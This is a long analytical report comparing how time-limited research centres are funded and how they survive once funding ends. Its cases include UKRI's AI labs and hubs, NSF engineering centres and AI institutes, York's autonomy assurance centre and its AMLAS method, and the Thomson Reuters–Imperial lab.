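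UKRI also asked more of the host universities than it had for the AI hubs, whose bids could not include letters of support. It required a statement, approved by the vice-chancellor or an equivalent, on how the university would recruit and keep staff around the grant dates and help the lab towards "sustainability". UKRI counted the university's support in the assessment but told reviewers not to reward offers of extra matched funding. Senior managers therefore have to consider whether to keep the lab open after 2032 before the first grant starts, though the university is not obliged to keep it open.

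### Students for six years, researchers for 18 months

The doctoral grant does not depend on the stage gate, so UKRI will pay for a lab's students whether or not the lab gets its second research grant. Each lab will take at least ten students on four-year studentships, starting in the 2026-27 or 2027-28 academic year. Even a student who begins in October 2027 can finish within the six years.

The labs' research staff have no such protection. UKRI told each lab to budget for the equivalent of at least six full-time research staff, so that someone would have time to help the students. If a lab fails the stage gate, the money for those staff stops in October 2027. A student who started in autumn 2026 would then be 13 months into a doctorate, and one who started in autumn 2027 about a month in. The university cannot use the training grant to keep a postdoctoral researcher, because UKRI does not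 allow transfers between the two grants.

UKRI anticipated this problem and required applicants to show that they had enough supervisors and pastoral support for all the students even without the second grant. Without it, the students would keep their stipends and supervisors but could lose the team they had come to join. That is still better than making their stipends depend on the review, since few good candidates would accept a four-year doctorate with only 18 months of guaranteed pay.

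Recruiting experienced staff is harder. In September 2026 the University of Oxford was advertising BOLD fellowships for senior researchers, months before anyone could know the result. The first research grant could cover only ten months' salary for a fellow who joined in January 2027. If Oxford offered a three-year contract and BOLD failed, the university would have to fund the other 26 months itself or make the fellow redundant.

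EPSRC timed the stage gate to give fixed-term staff at least six months' notice. If EPSRC meets its February target, they will have almost nine months.

SOFAIR could also help some people from the AI Hub in Generative Models. David Barber leads SOFAIR and directs the hub, according to Gen AI Hub's *David Barber to lead national research lab to make AI more accessible*. If SOFAIR passes, it will have more than three years of funding left when the hub closes in January 2029. The hub's researchers would still need to win jobs at SOFAIR, and their work would have to fit the lab's programme.

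### When a director knows

| Award | Length | When the director learns about the next money | Notice before the current money ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| York's first quantum grant | 5 years | By July 2019 | At least 4 months |
| Quantum hubs funded in 2019 | 5 years | Planned for January to April 2024 | 7 to 10 months |
| Ten-year award | Usually 10 years | At a review at least 2 years before the end | About 2 years |
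| First research grants for SOFAIR and BOLD | 18 months | Target of early February 2027 | Almost 9 months |
| UKRI's AI hubs | 5 years | No announced process | Unknown |

The labs and the 2019 quantum hubs get similar notice of losing their funding, but the loss would affect them very differently. A lab that fails after 18 months will have hired few people, and many of its academics will return to groups that existed before it, whereas York's communications hub had been running for ten years when its second phase ended. A stage gate reduces the disruption of failure by making it happen earlier, but the lab has to recruit its first staff when it can offer them the least job security.

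A ten-year award gives the longest notice, but few university centres are likely to get one. The 2024 quantum competition is a more realistic model for the AI hubs, since UKRI could repeat it without creating a new kind of grant. On the same timetable, UKRI would have started planning the next round of AI hubs around March 2026 and would open the competition by the end of March 2027. UKRI's published list of calls does not include such a competition.

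## Time-limited national centres in the United States: engineering research centres and AI institutes

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of American university research outside medicine, has mostly expected its centres to manage without a further funding contest, unlike the quantum hubs, whose universities could enter one each time a grant ran out. Since 1985 NSF has funded each Engineering Research Centre (ERC) for about ten years and then stopped. By June 2025, 57 ERCs had reached that point. They work on subjects such as microchips, manufacturing and medical devices rather than AI safety, but their history is useful here for what it shows about survival. NSF's newer AI institutes, one of which studies trustworthy AI, get five years of funding at a time.

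### The life of an Engineering Research Centre

An ERC brings several disciplines together to develop a complete engineering system, with companies as paying members. It must also involve undergraduates in research, and many centres have run programmes for schools. Under NSF's 2024 call for new centres, *Gen-4 Engineering Research Centers*, each centre can get about $26 million for its first five years, roughly twice what a large UK AI hub gets. Funding for a second five years depends on the centre's performance and a review. The universities must contribute their own money, and NSF allows no extensions.

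NSF made the first awards in 1985 for five years without deciding what would follow, so the centres' directors did not know how long their funding would last. According to *NSF Program Management*, the ERC Association's history of how NSF ran the programme, the White House budget office then asked for an end point, and NSF chose 11 years. NSF's governing board later cut this to 10, starting with the centres that opened in 1998.

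Reviewers visited each centre in its third and sixth years. A centre that passed the first review had funding until the end of its eighth year, and one that passed the second could complete the full term. Each review came about two years before the existing funding ran out. If a centre failed, NSF cut its funding by a third in each of the two remaining years so that doctoral students did not lose their support suddenly. Two of the first six centres failed their third-year review. Of the 64 centres that operated up to 2014, eight failed a review and another five had to repeat the sixth-year review.

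These reviews also gave directors a reason to exaggerate. The director of the University of Wisconsin's ERC overstated its industrial membership by nearly 50 per cent in reports to NSF, most seriously at the sixth-year review, and received a three-month prison sentence in 1999. NSF then required a senior university official to certify the membership figures.

By 1990 most directors expected to win a second full award when the first ended, and few were looking for other money. But of the thirteen centres from the programme's first four years that could compete again, ten did and three won. Only the centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) completed another ten years. NSF preferred to start centres in new fields.

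NSF responded by requiring centres to include a plan for supporting themselves in their sixth-year renewal proposals. Visiting reviewers then checked the plan every year. From 1994, NSF also reduced funding for successful centres over their final two years. In each of those years a centre got about 80 per cent of the previous year's amount, a rate that NSF later lowered to 67 per cent. At the lower rate, a centre with $4 million in its eighth year would get about $2.7 million in the ninth and $1.8 million in the tenth. Doctoral students finishing their theses had priority for the reduced funding.

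Many centres still started planning late. About half had begun by their sixth year, but more than a third waited until their last two or three years. The ERC Association now advises directors to ask their universities for permanent funding in years four to six, while people are still excited about the centre.

Centres that fail to win renewal get less warning under the current timetable than under the original one. Under NSF's reporting guidelines, centres submit their renewal proposals in the fourth or fifth year, so a centre that is turned down probably has a year or less of its first award left.

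### What remained after the money stopped

Williams and Lewis (2010), in *Post-Graduation Status of National Science Foundation Engineering Research Centers*, surveyed the 33 engineering research centres that had completed their funding by then. They found that 27, or 82 per cent, still existed as functioning units on campus with some of the features of an engineering research centre. Of these, 23 still involved undergraduates and combined research, teaching and work with industry on a whole engineering system.

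Most of the surviving centres were smaller. Their median income was about $2 million a year, less than half of what NSF alone had paid some centres in their peak years. The mean was $6 million because a few had grown much larger. The second column below includes centres that had closed by the time of the survey.

| Centres reporting | All that responded | Survivors only |
|---|---|---|
| Less money | More than 80% | More than 70% |
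| Fewer academics | 62% | 47% |
| Fewer graduate students | 57% | 40% |
| Fewer undergraduates | 70% | 57% |

The losses were uneven because centres had used NSF's money for things nobody else would pay for, including laboratory technicians, administrators, undergraduate research and visits to schools. About 60 per cent of centres abolished the post of education director, and half ended their programmes to recruit women and minorities. Companies were willing to pay for research but generally considered education the university's job.

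The effect on basic research is less clear. Williams and Lewis list basic research among the activities most at risk, and most centres took on more short-term, applied projects as they came to rely on companies. Yet only a few reported that they did less interdisciplinary fundamental research. They may have added applied work without giving up much else, or directors may have counted some applied work as fundamental. An earlier study for NSF, by SRI International in 2000, found that strong industry support could even make a centre less likely to survive in its original form, because companies valued long-term research but would not fund it.

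Centres also lost the prestige of NSF's name, which had helped them raise other money. Some companies asked why NSF was abandoning a centre if its research was so good, and their representatives then found it harder to justify the membership fee.

Two of the surviving centres show how widely outcomes varied around the average. Mississippi State University's centre for computer simulation had a budget of about $17 million when its NSF funding ended in 2001. By 2010 it had become a confederation of centres with almost $50 million, and its number of staff and students had doubled to 486. The University of Maryland's centre, now the Institute for Systems Research, obtained a permanent line in the state budget, initially worth $600,000 a year. This is about as secure as funding for a university centre can get, but the ERC Association reports that the institute has struggled to keep its share of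 the state money and lost staff over a decade.

Money from the host university helped but was not essential. Among the early centres, those at Brigham Young and Carnegie Mellon received annual support from their universities and survived, but so did those at Lehigh, Ohio State, Illinois and Texas A&M, which received none. The centres at Columbia, Colorado and North Carolina State also received none, and they closed. The Colorado centre had expected to keep the royalties it earned, but the university took them.

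### Who answered, and what counts as survival

Twenty-six of the 33 centres replied to the survey, and 14 answered a longer set of questions. Nearly all the replies came from current directors, who had good reason to describe their centres as successes. Williams and Lewis acknowledge that they had less information about the centres that did badly. The 82 per cent covers all 33 centres, so Williams and Lewis classified seven of them without survey answers.

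NSF had commissioned the work, and both authors had ties to the programme. Jim Williams had been executive director of an ERC at Carnegie Mellon, and Courtland Lewis had advised the programme since 1990. NSF chose Williams partly because it thought directors would be more candid with a former colleague. The directors may well have been more candid, since three-quarters of them told him that NSF was too optimistic about centres supporting themselves.

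A bigger problem is that the survey left out centres that failed a review. NSF had funded 54 centres by 2009, of which 33 had completed their funding and 15 were still receiving it. The other six had presumably lost their funding early. If all six closed, 27 of 39 centres survived, or 69 per cent. The rate would be slightly higher without the MIT centre's first award, which counts as a loss even though the centre continued under a second award that counts as a survivor.

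The survival rate also depends on how long the centres had been without NSF's money. Only eight of the 14 that started between 1985 and 1988 still existed in 2010, compared with all 19 that started later. Williams and Lewis suggest that the early centres wasted time on bids for a second award, which is plausible. But most of the early centres had been without NSF's money for more than ten years, and some of the later ones for only two. Eight out of 14 is therefore probably a better guide than 82 per cent to whether a centre will outlast its grant by a decade.

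The newest figure, from the ERC Association's *Status of ERCs by Year*, is only a little lower, at about 77 per cent of 57 centres, or roughly 44, in June 2025. This suggests that centres have not collapsed in large numbers since 2010, but the association doesn't explain who checked them or how. Like the 2010 survey, the figure covers only centres that completed their NSF funding.

The number of centres that still exist is a weak measure, even when it is accurate. Two of the 27 survivors in 2010 had only one or two academics, and another had become a university department. An internal NSF survey in 2005 recorded Minnesota's centre as closed, but Williams and Lewis list it as active. They also describe an unnamed centre, possibly Minnesota's, that a departing director shut down and the university revived at the request of its industrial advisers. A centre can evidently close and reopen between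 surveys, perhaps with few of the same staff.

The survey also does not show what would have happened without NSF funding. Judging what ten years of funding achieved would require comparing the centres with groups that narrowly lost the competition, and none of the surveys did that.

### The AI institutes and their first renewals

NSF began funding National AI Research Institutes in 2020 with seven institutes, according to Granted AI's *NSF Announces $100M for AI Research Institutes*, and there were 29 by the summer of 2025. They cover subjects from agriculture to drug discovery, and most do not work mainly on safety. Unlike ERCs, they do not start with a planned ten-year term.

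At least four of the first seven AI institutes have had their funding renewed for another five years. In July 2025 NSF announced $100 million for five institutes and a national office to connect the network. Three of the five were renewals: the University of Texas at Austin's institute on the foundations of machine learning, Colorado's on AI in classrooms and Illinois's on designing molecules. The other two, led by Cornell and Brown, were new. IAIFI, a collaboration on AI and physics that includes MIT and Harvard, announced its own five-year renewal separately. Davidson (2025), in *UT to Lead the Next Gen of AI*, calls the Texas institute one of only five to have its funding renewed, but that figure seems to include the two new institutes.

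The renewed institutes received about as much as before. The network office receives $5 million over five years, according to UC Davis, which runs it. That leaves $95 million for the five institutes, an average of $19 million each. Some of this comes from companies. Capital One, for example, is paying $1 million a year towards the Brown institute, which aims to make AI assistants safer.

Each institute also announced something new. Texas will extend its work on generative AI to protein engineering and medical imaging, Colorado will write a course on AI for schools, and the physics institute has added Boston University. NSF similarly used to require a new vision from any ERC that wanted to compete again, though the AI institutes have done much better than the ERCs did. NSF didn't say in its announcement how many of the first seven applied or why it chose these.

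The renewals came late. The institutes all started in 2020, so their first five years would have ended by December 2025. Researchers who relied on public announcements had at most five months' notice, though directors may have heard earlier.

### Maryland's institute for trustworthy AI

The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS), which the University of Maryland (2023) announced in May 2023, is the closest of the institutes to an AI safety centre. It has $20 million over five years from NSF and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. At about $4 million a year, its cost is similar to that of the renewed institutes.

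TRAILS studies what makes people trust AI systems and whether that trust is justified. Its computer scientists work with lawyers, social scientists and the communities the systems affect. Its work is on safety in the broad sense of preventing harm from systems already in use, and is closer to that of Responsible AI UK than to research on losing control of very capable AI.

Maryland leads the institute with George Washington University, and Morgan State and Cornell are also members. Hal Daumé III, a computer scientist at Maryland, is both director and principal investigator, the American term for the academic responsible for a grant. TRAILS's *On a Mission* lists several outside participants but records no cash contributions from them. They include Arthur AI, which sells tools for monitoring AI models, and FinRegLab, a non-profit that studies technology in finance.

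TRAILS gives some of its money to new projects in successive rounds. In the fourth round, in August 2026, it awarded just over $515,000 to five teams across the four universities, in grants of $40,000 to $160,000. One team will study how to restore trust after an AI system fails, and another will help local governments with AI policy. The grants are meant to produce early results that help the winners compete for larger awards elsewhere, so TRAILS is already using NSF's money to prepare for the end of NSF funding. Still, $515,000 is less than 3 per cent of the total award.

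TRAILS's five-year award, announced in May 2023, should end in 2028. When the institute opened, Daumé said the team would look for other partners and investment to sustain it after that, according to TRAILS's *With NSF Support, A Group of Tech and Policy Experts Team Up*. As of December 2026, TRAILS does not seem to have announced a renewal or a replacement for the $20 million. If NSF keeps to the timetable of the first renewals, the public will not know whether the award has been renewed until a few months before it ends.

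Maryland's engineering centre previously faced the end of its time-limited funding and survived because the state legislature intervened. There is no sign yet of a similar arrangement for TRAILS.

### The budget disputes of 2025 and 2026

The first renewals came at a chaotic time for NSF. In April and May 2025, the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency terminated about 1,750 NSF grants, according to *NSF in June 2026* (Griffin, 2026). The administration also proposed to cut NSF's budget for the 2026 financial year to $3.9 billion. Congress instead provided $8.75 billion, almost the same as two years earlier.

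The administration again proposed cutting NSF's budget for 2027. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) sets out a budget of just under $4 billion, excluding the cost of a new Antarctic ship, which Granted AI (2026) calculates would be a 54 per cent cut. AI would get $655 million, about a sixth of the total, because the administration has made it a priority. TRAILS faces a second risk because the administration also wants to cut NIST's budget by 28 per cent, according to APS News (2026).

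So far, large centres have done better than the budget proposals suggested. NSF renewed the AI institutes only two months after the wave of terminations. In August 2026 it gave more than $290 million to eight quantum institutes, five of them renewals at about $28 million to $37 million each. Congress, not the administration, sets the final budget, and it had already rejected one cut of this size.

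The disputes have nevertheless made it harder for directors to plan. An institute whose grant ends in 2028 needs money from budgets that Congress has not yet passed, and the terminations showed that even an existing grant was not safe. NSF's engineering directorate has also reorganised its four divisions, including the one that runs the ERCs, into four sections.

### Would tapering help a five-year grant?

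UKRI funds its AI hubs for 60 months, with no taper, no renewal review and no required plan for independence. It could have copied the American taper without spending more. The table compares a £9.6 million grant paid in equal annual amounts with a grant of the same total in which each of the last two years pays 67 per cent of the previous year's amount. The tapered version is illustrative and does not come from UKRI.

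| Year of grant | Level payments (£ million) | Tapered payments (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1.92 a year | 2.33 a year |
| 4 | 1.92 | 1.56 |
| 5 | 1.92 | 1.05 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |

If a postdoctoral researcher costs about £96,000 a year with overheads, the level grant would support 20 people until it ended. The tapered grant would support 24 for three years, then 16, then 11. Fewer people would lose their jobs at once, and the hub would need only about £1 million a year from elsewhere to keep the last 11. But it would start shrinking after three years, when some of its researchers had only just become productive, whereas an ERC gets eight years before its taper starts. A hub that recruited slowly would also struggle to spend the larger early payments.

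NSF gave its centres both a taper and an official reason to raise independence with their universities years in advance. A hub director can partly create a taper through the spending profile agreed with UKRI, but that would not provide the official reason.

There is little evidence that tapering by itself keeps centres open. NSF funding for the centres at Duke, Colorado and North Carolina State ended in 1998 or 1999, after NSF had introduced the taper, and all three had closed by 2010. Later centres did better, but they also started planning earlier and had spent less time without NSF funding by the time of the survey.

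The ERC survival rates probably overstate a British hub's chances. They come from centres that had about ten years to build laboratories, courses and relationships with companies, and 40 per cent of the directors surveyed doubted whether even that was long enough. The ERCs that failed their first review, and so had five years of funding in total, would be a closer match, but nobody seems to have published a survey of what happened to them.

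## York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy: a foundation programme that became a centre

The Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity, has paid for much of the University of York's research on the safety of autonomous systems since January 2018. The funding should last until 2028, about as long as NSF supports an Engineering Research Centre, but the first grant covered only a five-year project, the Assuring Autonomy International Programme. When that ended in 2023, the Foundation and the university followed it with the Centre for Assuring Autonomy.

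### Where the Foundation gets its money

The Foundation dates from 2012 and owns Lloyd's Register Group, a company that inspects more than 9,000 ships a year and writes technical rules for building and maintaining them. (Neither is part of the Lloyd's of London insurance market.) The company gives some of its profit to the Foundation, which also earns income from investments. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Report and financial statements 30 June 2025* (2025) gives these figures for the charity alone:

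| Year to 30 June | 2024 (£ million) | 2025 (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Donations from the company | 20.0 | 5.0 |
| Investment income | 9.6 | 8.0 |
| Total income | 29.6 | 13.0 |
| Grants | 18.1 | 17.6 |
| Total spending, including grants | 26.8 | 26.1 |

The company's donation fell by three-quarters, but grants hardly changed. Investment gains of £7.8 million covered more than half of the gap between income and spending in 2025, and the Foundation's reserves covered the rest. Most of those reserves are in an endowment, which has grown to £320.1 million from the £206.4 million that the company transferred in 2012. The trustees may spend the capital as well as the returns, although they must keep £100 million for the company's pension scheme in case the company becomes insolvent. One poor year in shipping is therefore unlikely to stop York's grant.

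The Foundation can spend only what the company pays it, which is much less than its reported income. The Charity Commission's *Financial history LLOYD'S REGISTER FOUNDATION* lists its income for the same year as £691.74 million, but that figure includes the company's trading income.

Its charitable purpose is to promote high technical standards that protect life and property "at sea, on land and in the air", and to advance public education. In 2016 it published a review of robotics and autonomous systems, which identified the difficulty of assuring and regulating them as one of the biggest obstacles to their use. *Introduction to the Assuring Autonomy International Programme* (Kelly, 2018) describes York's programme as a response to that review. The company also has an interest in the subject, since owners of autonomous ships will need someone to certify the vessels.

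### £12 million, then £10 million

| | Assuring Autonomy International Programme | Centre for Assuring Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | January 2018 to 2023 | January 2024 to 2028 |
| Announced value | £12 million | £10 million |
| From the Foundation | £10 million | About £3.9 million (inferred) |
| From York and any others | £2 million | About £6.1 million (inferred) |
| Main task | Building knowledge and methods | Applying them, and training people |

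The University of York announced the programme's funding two months before the programme started (University of York, 2017). Kelly, then a professor on the programme, says York's £2 million was for "management and leadership", so some of it was probably existing staff time rather than new cash.

The programme lasted six years instead of the contracted five. The University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme* still gives its value as £12 million, so the extra year seems to have brought no extra money. UKRI does not allow its AI hubs an extension, even without extra money.

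York has not published a breakdown of the centre's £10 million. The amounts in the table are based on Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy*, which puts the charity's grants to York at £13.9 million for 2017 to 2028. Subtracting the programme's £10 million leaves £3.9 million for the centre. If that estimate is right, the Foundation's average contribution has fallen from about £1.7 million a year to £0.8 million, and York and others must provide most of the rest. The University of York's announcement of the centre, *£10 million pound Centre dedicated to safety assurance of AI and autonomy* (2024), mentions a £2 million gift for scholarships from the philanthropists Irwin and Joan Jacobs, which may be part of that money.

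The Foundation states the year its funding ends but not the month. Five years from January 2024 would run to the end of December 2028, a month before the AI hubs close.

### What the programme produced

York shared the £12 million with other organisations, which, according to Kelly, were to do significant parts of the work. In 2018 it offered awards of up to £500,000 for "demonstrators", projects that tested safety methods on real systems or prototypes. The first five included a system for managing medicines in Derby's intensive care unit, construction machines from Volvo in Sweden, and road vehicles in Japan. By the end of the programme, York had funded 26 demonstrators, trained more than 1,000 people and published 169 papers. Its researchers also contributed to BS 30440, a British standard for checking AI used in healthcare.

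One of the programme's main products is AMLAS, a method for assuring machine-learning components, which York published in February 2021. With conventional software, engineers can write down what each part should do and check the code against it. A trained model gets its behaviour from data, so reading the code reveals little about when it will fail. Under AMLAS, a developer, such as a company making a pedestrian detector for a self-driving car, builds a safety argument alongside the model in six steps.

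1. The developer sets the scope. Engineers have already worked out that the car must stop if somebody is on a crossing. The developer records which part of that duty falls on the detector, and the roads, speeds and weather in which it has to work.
2. The developer turns the duty into requirements for the model. Some concern performance, such as how often it must detect a person and how precisely it must locate them. Others concern robustness, such as working in rain or when a parked van hides someone's legs.
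3. The developer specifies and collects data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough for those requirements. Separate sets go to training, to the developer's own tests and to final verification.
4. The developer chooses a type of model, trains it and tests it, keeping a record of the reasons for each choice.
5. Someone checks the finished model against the requirements, using data that the people who trained it have not seen.
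6. The developer installs the model in the car, tests it with the real cameras and brakes, and decides how the car will notice and handle a wrong answer.

At each step the developer also writes down a claim and the evidence for it. These claims and evidence together form a safety case, a structured argument that an independent assessor or regulator can challenge. If, in the fifth step, the detector misses too many people at night, the company may have to go back to the third step and collect more night-time images.

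AMLAS covers only the component. York's later guidance, SACE, deals with the whole autonomous system, including what happens when a sound component gets into a situation its designers did not expect. Both methods are easier to apply to a system with a narrow job than to a large language model, because nobody can list all of a language model's tasks in advance. In 2025 the centre published the BIG argument. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* describes it as covering technical and social questions across a whole system. The guidance needs this kind of revision to stay useful, and a programme that had closed in 2023 could not have paid for it.

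There is less evidence about who uses AMLAS. In Sweden, Markus Borg and colleagues applied the whole method to SMIRK, an experimental emergency braking system that they ran in a simulator, and published the safety case. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Report and financial statements 30 June 2023* (2023) records more than 1,200 downloads of York's guidance, but a download does not show that anyone followed it. At the centre's first symposium, in October 2025, speakers discussed how companies and regulators were applying the methods. The centre's summary of the event, *From Innovation to Assurance* (2025), doesn't name a commercial product that went through AMLAS.

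### Giving away the guidance and selling the help

AMLAS is free to read, so York earns nothing from it directly. Charging would probably have limited its use, and much of a method's value comes from regulators and suppliers all knowing it. But a company may still need help applying the guidance, and York, which developed it, is an obvious choice.

Training is the simplest thing to sell. York launched a short professional course on autonomous systems in 2021 and also teaches a master's module on assuring them. It now offers courses designed for particular industries and for regulators, and it added a full day of professional training to the 2025 symposium. Repeating a course costs little extra, but if York made an illustrative £500 per person after expenses, it would need 192 participants a year to cover one postdoctoral researcher at £96,000. The programme trained about 170 people a year,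 and York does not say how many of them paid.

The centre has won at least one commission to advise a regulator, though it came from the Foundation itself. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, was drafting a safety code for autonomous ships, and the Foundation asked the centre's experts for a rapid independent assessment. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Report and financial statements 30 June 2024* (2024) credits their findings with helping to show that the code needed more work. Much of the centre's other advice is probably unpaid. For example, its director, John McDermid, was a senior adviser on the international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, a role that is good for York's reputation but may not bring in any money.

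Industry projects can be larger. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy offers contract research, consultancy and knowledge transfer partnerships, in which a graduate employed by the university works on a company's problem, partly with public funding. It has worked with NATS, which runs much of Britain's air traffic control, on tools that make decisions automatically. In 2025 it began a partnership with DNV, a Norwegian company that competes with Lloyd's Register in certifying ships. According to DNV's *New partnership significant step towards safety assurance in Maritime Autonomy*, the project will support two full-time doctoral students. Because Lloyd's Register belongs to the centre's main funder, working with a competitor makes the centre's claim to independence easier to believe.

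York does not appear to publish how much the centre earns from training, advice or industry. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell whether this income could replace the Foundation's £0.8 million a year or only add to it. New research grants may matter more. In April 2025, for example, the centre won funding from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government funder of high-risk research, to study how the most capable AI models could be used safely in self-driving cars (Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *2025 news* (2025)).

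### Why a centre followed

The best-documented reason the programme became a centre is that the Foundation wanted to continue funding the work. It awarded the follow-on funding in the year to June 2023, which gave York at least six months' notice before the programme ended, compared with about four months for York's quantum communications hub in 2019. The Foundation said it wanted to get the programme's methods into industry and develop skills, and it later described the centre as "building on the success" of the first grant. It renewed its data-centric engineering programme at the Alan Turing Institute at the same time and for the same reasons, so York also benefited from a wider decision to put the results of earlier grants to use.

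There is also good evidence that the university's contribution helped make the centre as large as it is, since the Foundation's £13.9 million could not have paid for both a £10 million share of the programme and a £10 million centre. But it is not clear whether York's offer persuaded the Foundation to renew or came after the Foundation had agreed.

York's reputation probably counted for more in the first grant than in the second. By 2017 the university had worked on safety-critical systems for 30 years, and McDermid said the programme would build on that work. By 2023 the Foundation had five years of York's results to judge.

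Permanent posts kept the expertise in York. The University of York's *Project team* describes Ibrahim Habli, who co-led the programme's research, as a Reader (a senior academic) and deputy head of the computer science department. Staff in such posts would probably have stayed without a second grant. The programme's fixed-term researchers depended more on new funding, and York does not seem to have published how many moved to the centre.

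In 2019 York announced a £35 million building for research on safe autonomy, and the cost had reached £45 million by the time the Institute for Safe Autonomy opened. The Foundation wrote in its 2023 report that the programme spent £41.6 million on creating the institute, which cannot be right if the programme had only £12 million. The Foundation probably attributed the university's whole building project to the programme. The institute gives the centre a base and places to test robots. University managers may have been reluctant to let York's best-known safety programme close so soon after paying for the building, but no public evidence shows that this influenced the decision. York also had other uses for the building, which houses communications and quantum laboratories.

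Radu Calinescu led York's resilience node in the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme and was also on the Assuring Autonomy team. The node therefore had much of the same reputation and access to some of the same permanent staff, but it resulted only in his one Responsible AI UK project, not a centre. Reputation and permanent posts were evidently not enough. The clearest difference is that the Assuring Autonomy programme had a funder willing to pay for a next stage.

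### When the Foundation's money ends

The Foundation's priorities have since changed. "Safety of digital systems" was one of seven challenges in its strategy for 2019 to 2024. Its strategy for 2024 to 2029 prioritises maritime safety, infrastructure and engineering skills, and the Foundation now lists the York centre under infrastructure. York's work on autonomous ships fits these priorities well, but its research on medical AI may be harder to justify. The Foundation has also left a field before, dropping food safety as a priority because it thought other organisations were better placed to continue the work.

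The Foundation can make longer commitments, and has promised £15 million over ten years to its own Global Safety Evidence Centre, which will collect research on how to prevent harm. As of December 2026, the Foundation does not appear to have announced anything for York beyond 2028. Under its present rules, the full board of trustees would have to approve a third grant of more than £2 million.

York will probably still have doctoral students in the subject by then. In 2023 it won one of UKRI's AI doctoral training centres, SAINTS, which specialises in keeping AI systems safe throughout their use. SAINTS took its first 12 students in September 2024 and should continue until about 2032, but York would need other funding for postdoctoral researchers.

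## Sponsored laboratories: Thomson Reuters at Imperial and the UK government's AI security laboratory

Thomson Reuters, which sells information and software to lawyers, accountants and other professionals, is supporting five years of AI research at Imperial College London. The UK government pays for the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), whose partners are Oxford, the Alan Turing Institute, Queen's University Belfast and the innovation company Plexal. Both sponsors work alongside the academics, whereas the Lloyd's Register Foundation mostly leaves the research to York. The academics get data and expertise they might not find elsewhere, but this closer involvement gives the sponsors more chances to influence what the academics study and publish.

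### The Imperial laboratory

Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London announced their Frontier AI Research Lab in December 2025 and formally launched it on 18 May 2026. Imperial's Department of Computing hosts it, according to Imperial College London's *Thomson Reuters–Imperial Frontier AI Research Lab*. Ntumba's *Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London announce new Frontier AI Lab* lists research subjects including AI agents, reasoning, basing a model's answers on documents, and evaluation and safety. The lab will also study how AI affects jobs, the economy and access to justice.

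Much of the safety work concerns reliability. *Imperial and Thomson Reuters mark launch of five-year Frontier AI partnership* (Langley, 2026) reports that the lab's director asked at the launch how to build "reliably truthful" systems and how people can keep meaningful oversight of systems that act on their own. Thomson Reuters has a commercial reason to care about truthfulness, because a lawyer who relies on an invented court case may stop paying for the software. It has less reason to fund work on catastrophic risks, which are not among the listed subjects.

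The director is Alessandra Russo, an Imperial professor of computational logic. Jonathan Richard Schwarz, head of AI research at Thomson Reuters, is an associate director and a visiting professor at Imperial. The other associate director is Felix Steffek, a law professor at Cambridge who works on legal AI and access to justice. In *Cambridge role in new AI research lab courtesy Canada-UK alliance*, Quested (2025) calls Cambridge's role important, but the partnership is between Imperial and Thomson Reuters, so that role may consist mainly of Steffek's work. Steffek is the only one of the three leaders whose main job is with neither partner. The lab's steering committee appointed him, but its membership isn't public, so it is hard to tell how much say Thomson Reuters had.

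The lab plans to fund about a dozen doctoral students, including some from overseas. According to Imperial College London's *Join us for a PhD*, the funding covers fees and a stipend for 42 months. The lab aims to enrol most of the group by October 2027, and a student who starts that month will have funding until the end of March 2031. Imperial has not said whether the lab's five years run from the announcement, and so end in December 2030, or from the formal launch, and so end in May 2031.

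The company has some say in who gets these places. The co-directors and the centre manager draw up the first shortlist, and successful candidates then apply formally to the department. Students may also have Schwarz as a supervisor. The lab's first student, Shengzhuang (Jerry) Chen, has both Russo and Schwarz as supervisors and is also a lead research scientist at Thomson Reuters. Joint posts like this are common in AI, and they let a student work on problems too large for a university group. But a student whose employer is also the sponsor has more to lose from a result that the company dislikes.

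Thomson Reuters contributes its research scientists' time and its own content on specialised subjects such as law. The computing cluster that Ntumba mentions belongs to Imperial, although both organisations describe their computing as shared.

### The Thomson model

The lab's first large result is Thomson, a language model that the company built partly on the lab's research. Silverman reports in *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach that could broaden access* that it cost $40 million to develop and rivals the leading models, which cost billions.

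Thomson Reuters started with Qwen, an open-source model, and trained it further on professional tasks. Models often lose old skills as they learn new ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Schwarz's team tried several remedies. In one of the most successful, they trained the model intensively on the new tasks and then blended its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, with those of the original. In the simplest kind of blending, each final weight is an average of the old and new values.

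The team compared the remedies using CapTrack, the lab's method for evaluating whether a model can do a task, whether it does so by default, and how it does it. To make the model safer, the researchers looked for patterns of activity inside it that accompanied unwanted behaviour, and adjusted the model's weights to weaken those patterns. They then trained the model to prefer answers that followed the Public AI Constitution, a set of principles written by experts from several countries.

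The team has described these methods in a public report, and they could help anyone who adapts an open model. Other researchers can try the blending on a different model, but they cannot repeat the whole experiment without the company's data. The Thomson Reuters–Imperial Frontier AI Research Lab's *Publications* dates the report to August 2026, more than a year before most of the doctoral students are due to have started. Chen is the report's first author and Schwarz its last. Company staff therefore probably did much of the work on the lab's flagship research so far, which is also its sponsor's product.

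### What Imperial and Thomson Reuters have disclosed

The partners have disclosed a good deal about the research and very little about the contract.

| Subject | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Multi-year funding, which the partners call "guaranteed" | The sum, and how much of it is cash |
| Choice of research | The subjects, the three leaders and the existence of a steering committee | Who sits on the committee, and whether the company can veto a project |
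| Publication | A commitment to publish openly, and a list of papers | Whether the company can delay a paper or remove material |
| Ownership | Thomson Reuters developed the Thomson model | Who owns the lab's methods, software and any jointly trained models |
| Data | Researchers can use company content | Whether outsiders can check results, and whether access continues after five years |
| Early closure | The five-year term | How much notice either side must give, and who would then pay the students |

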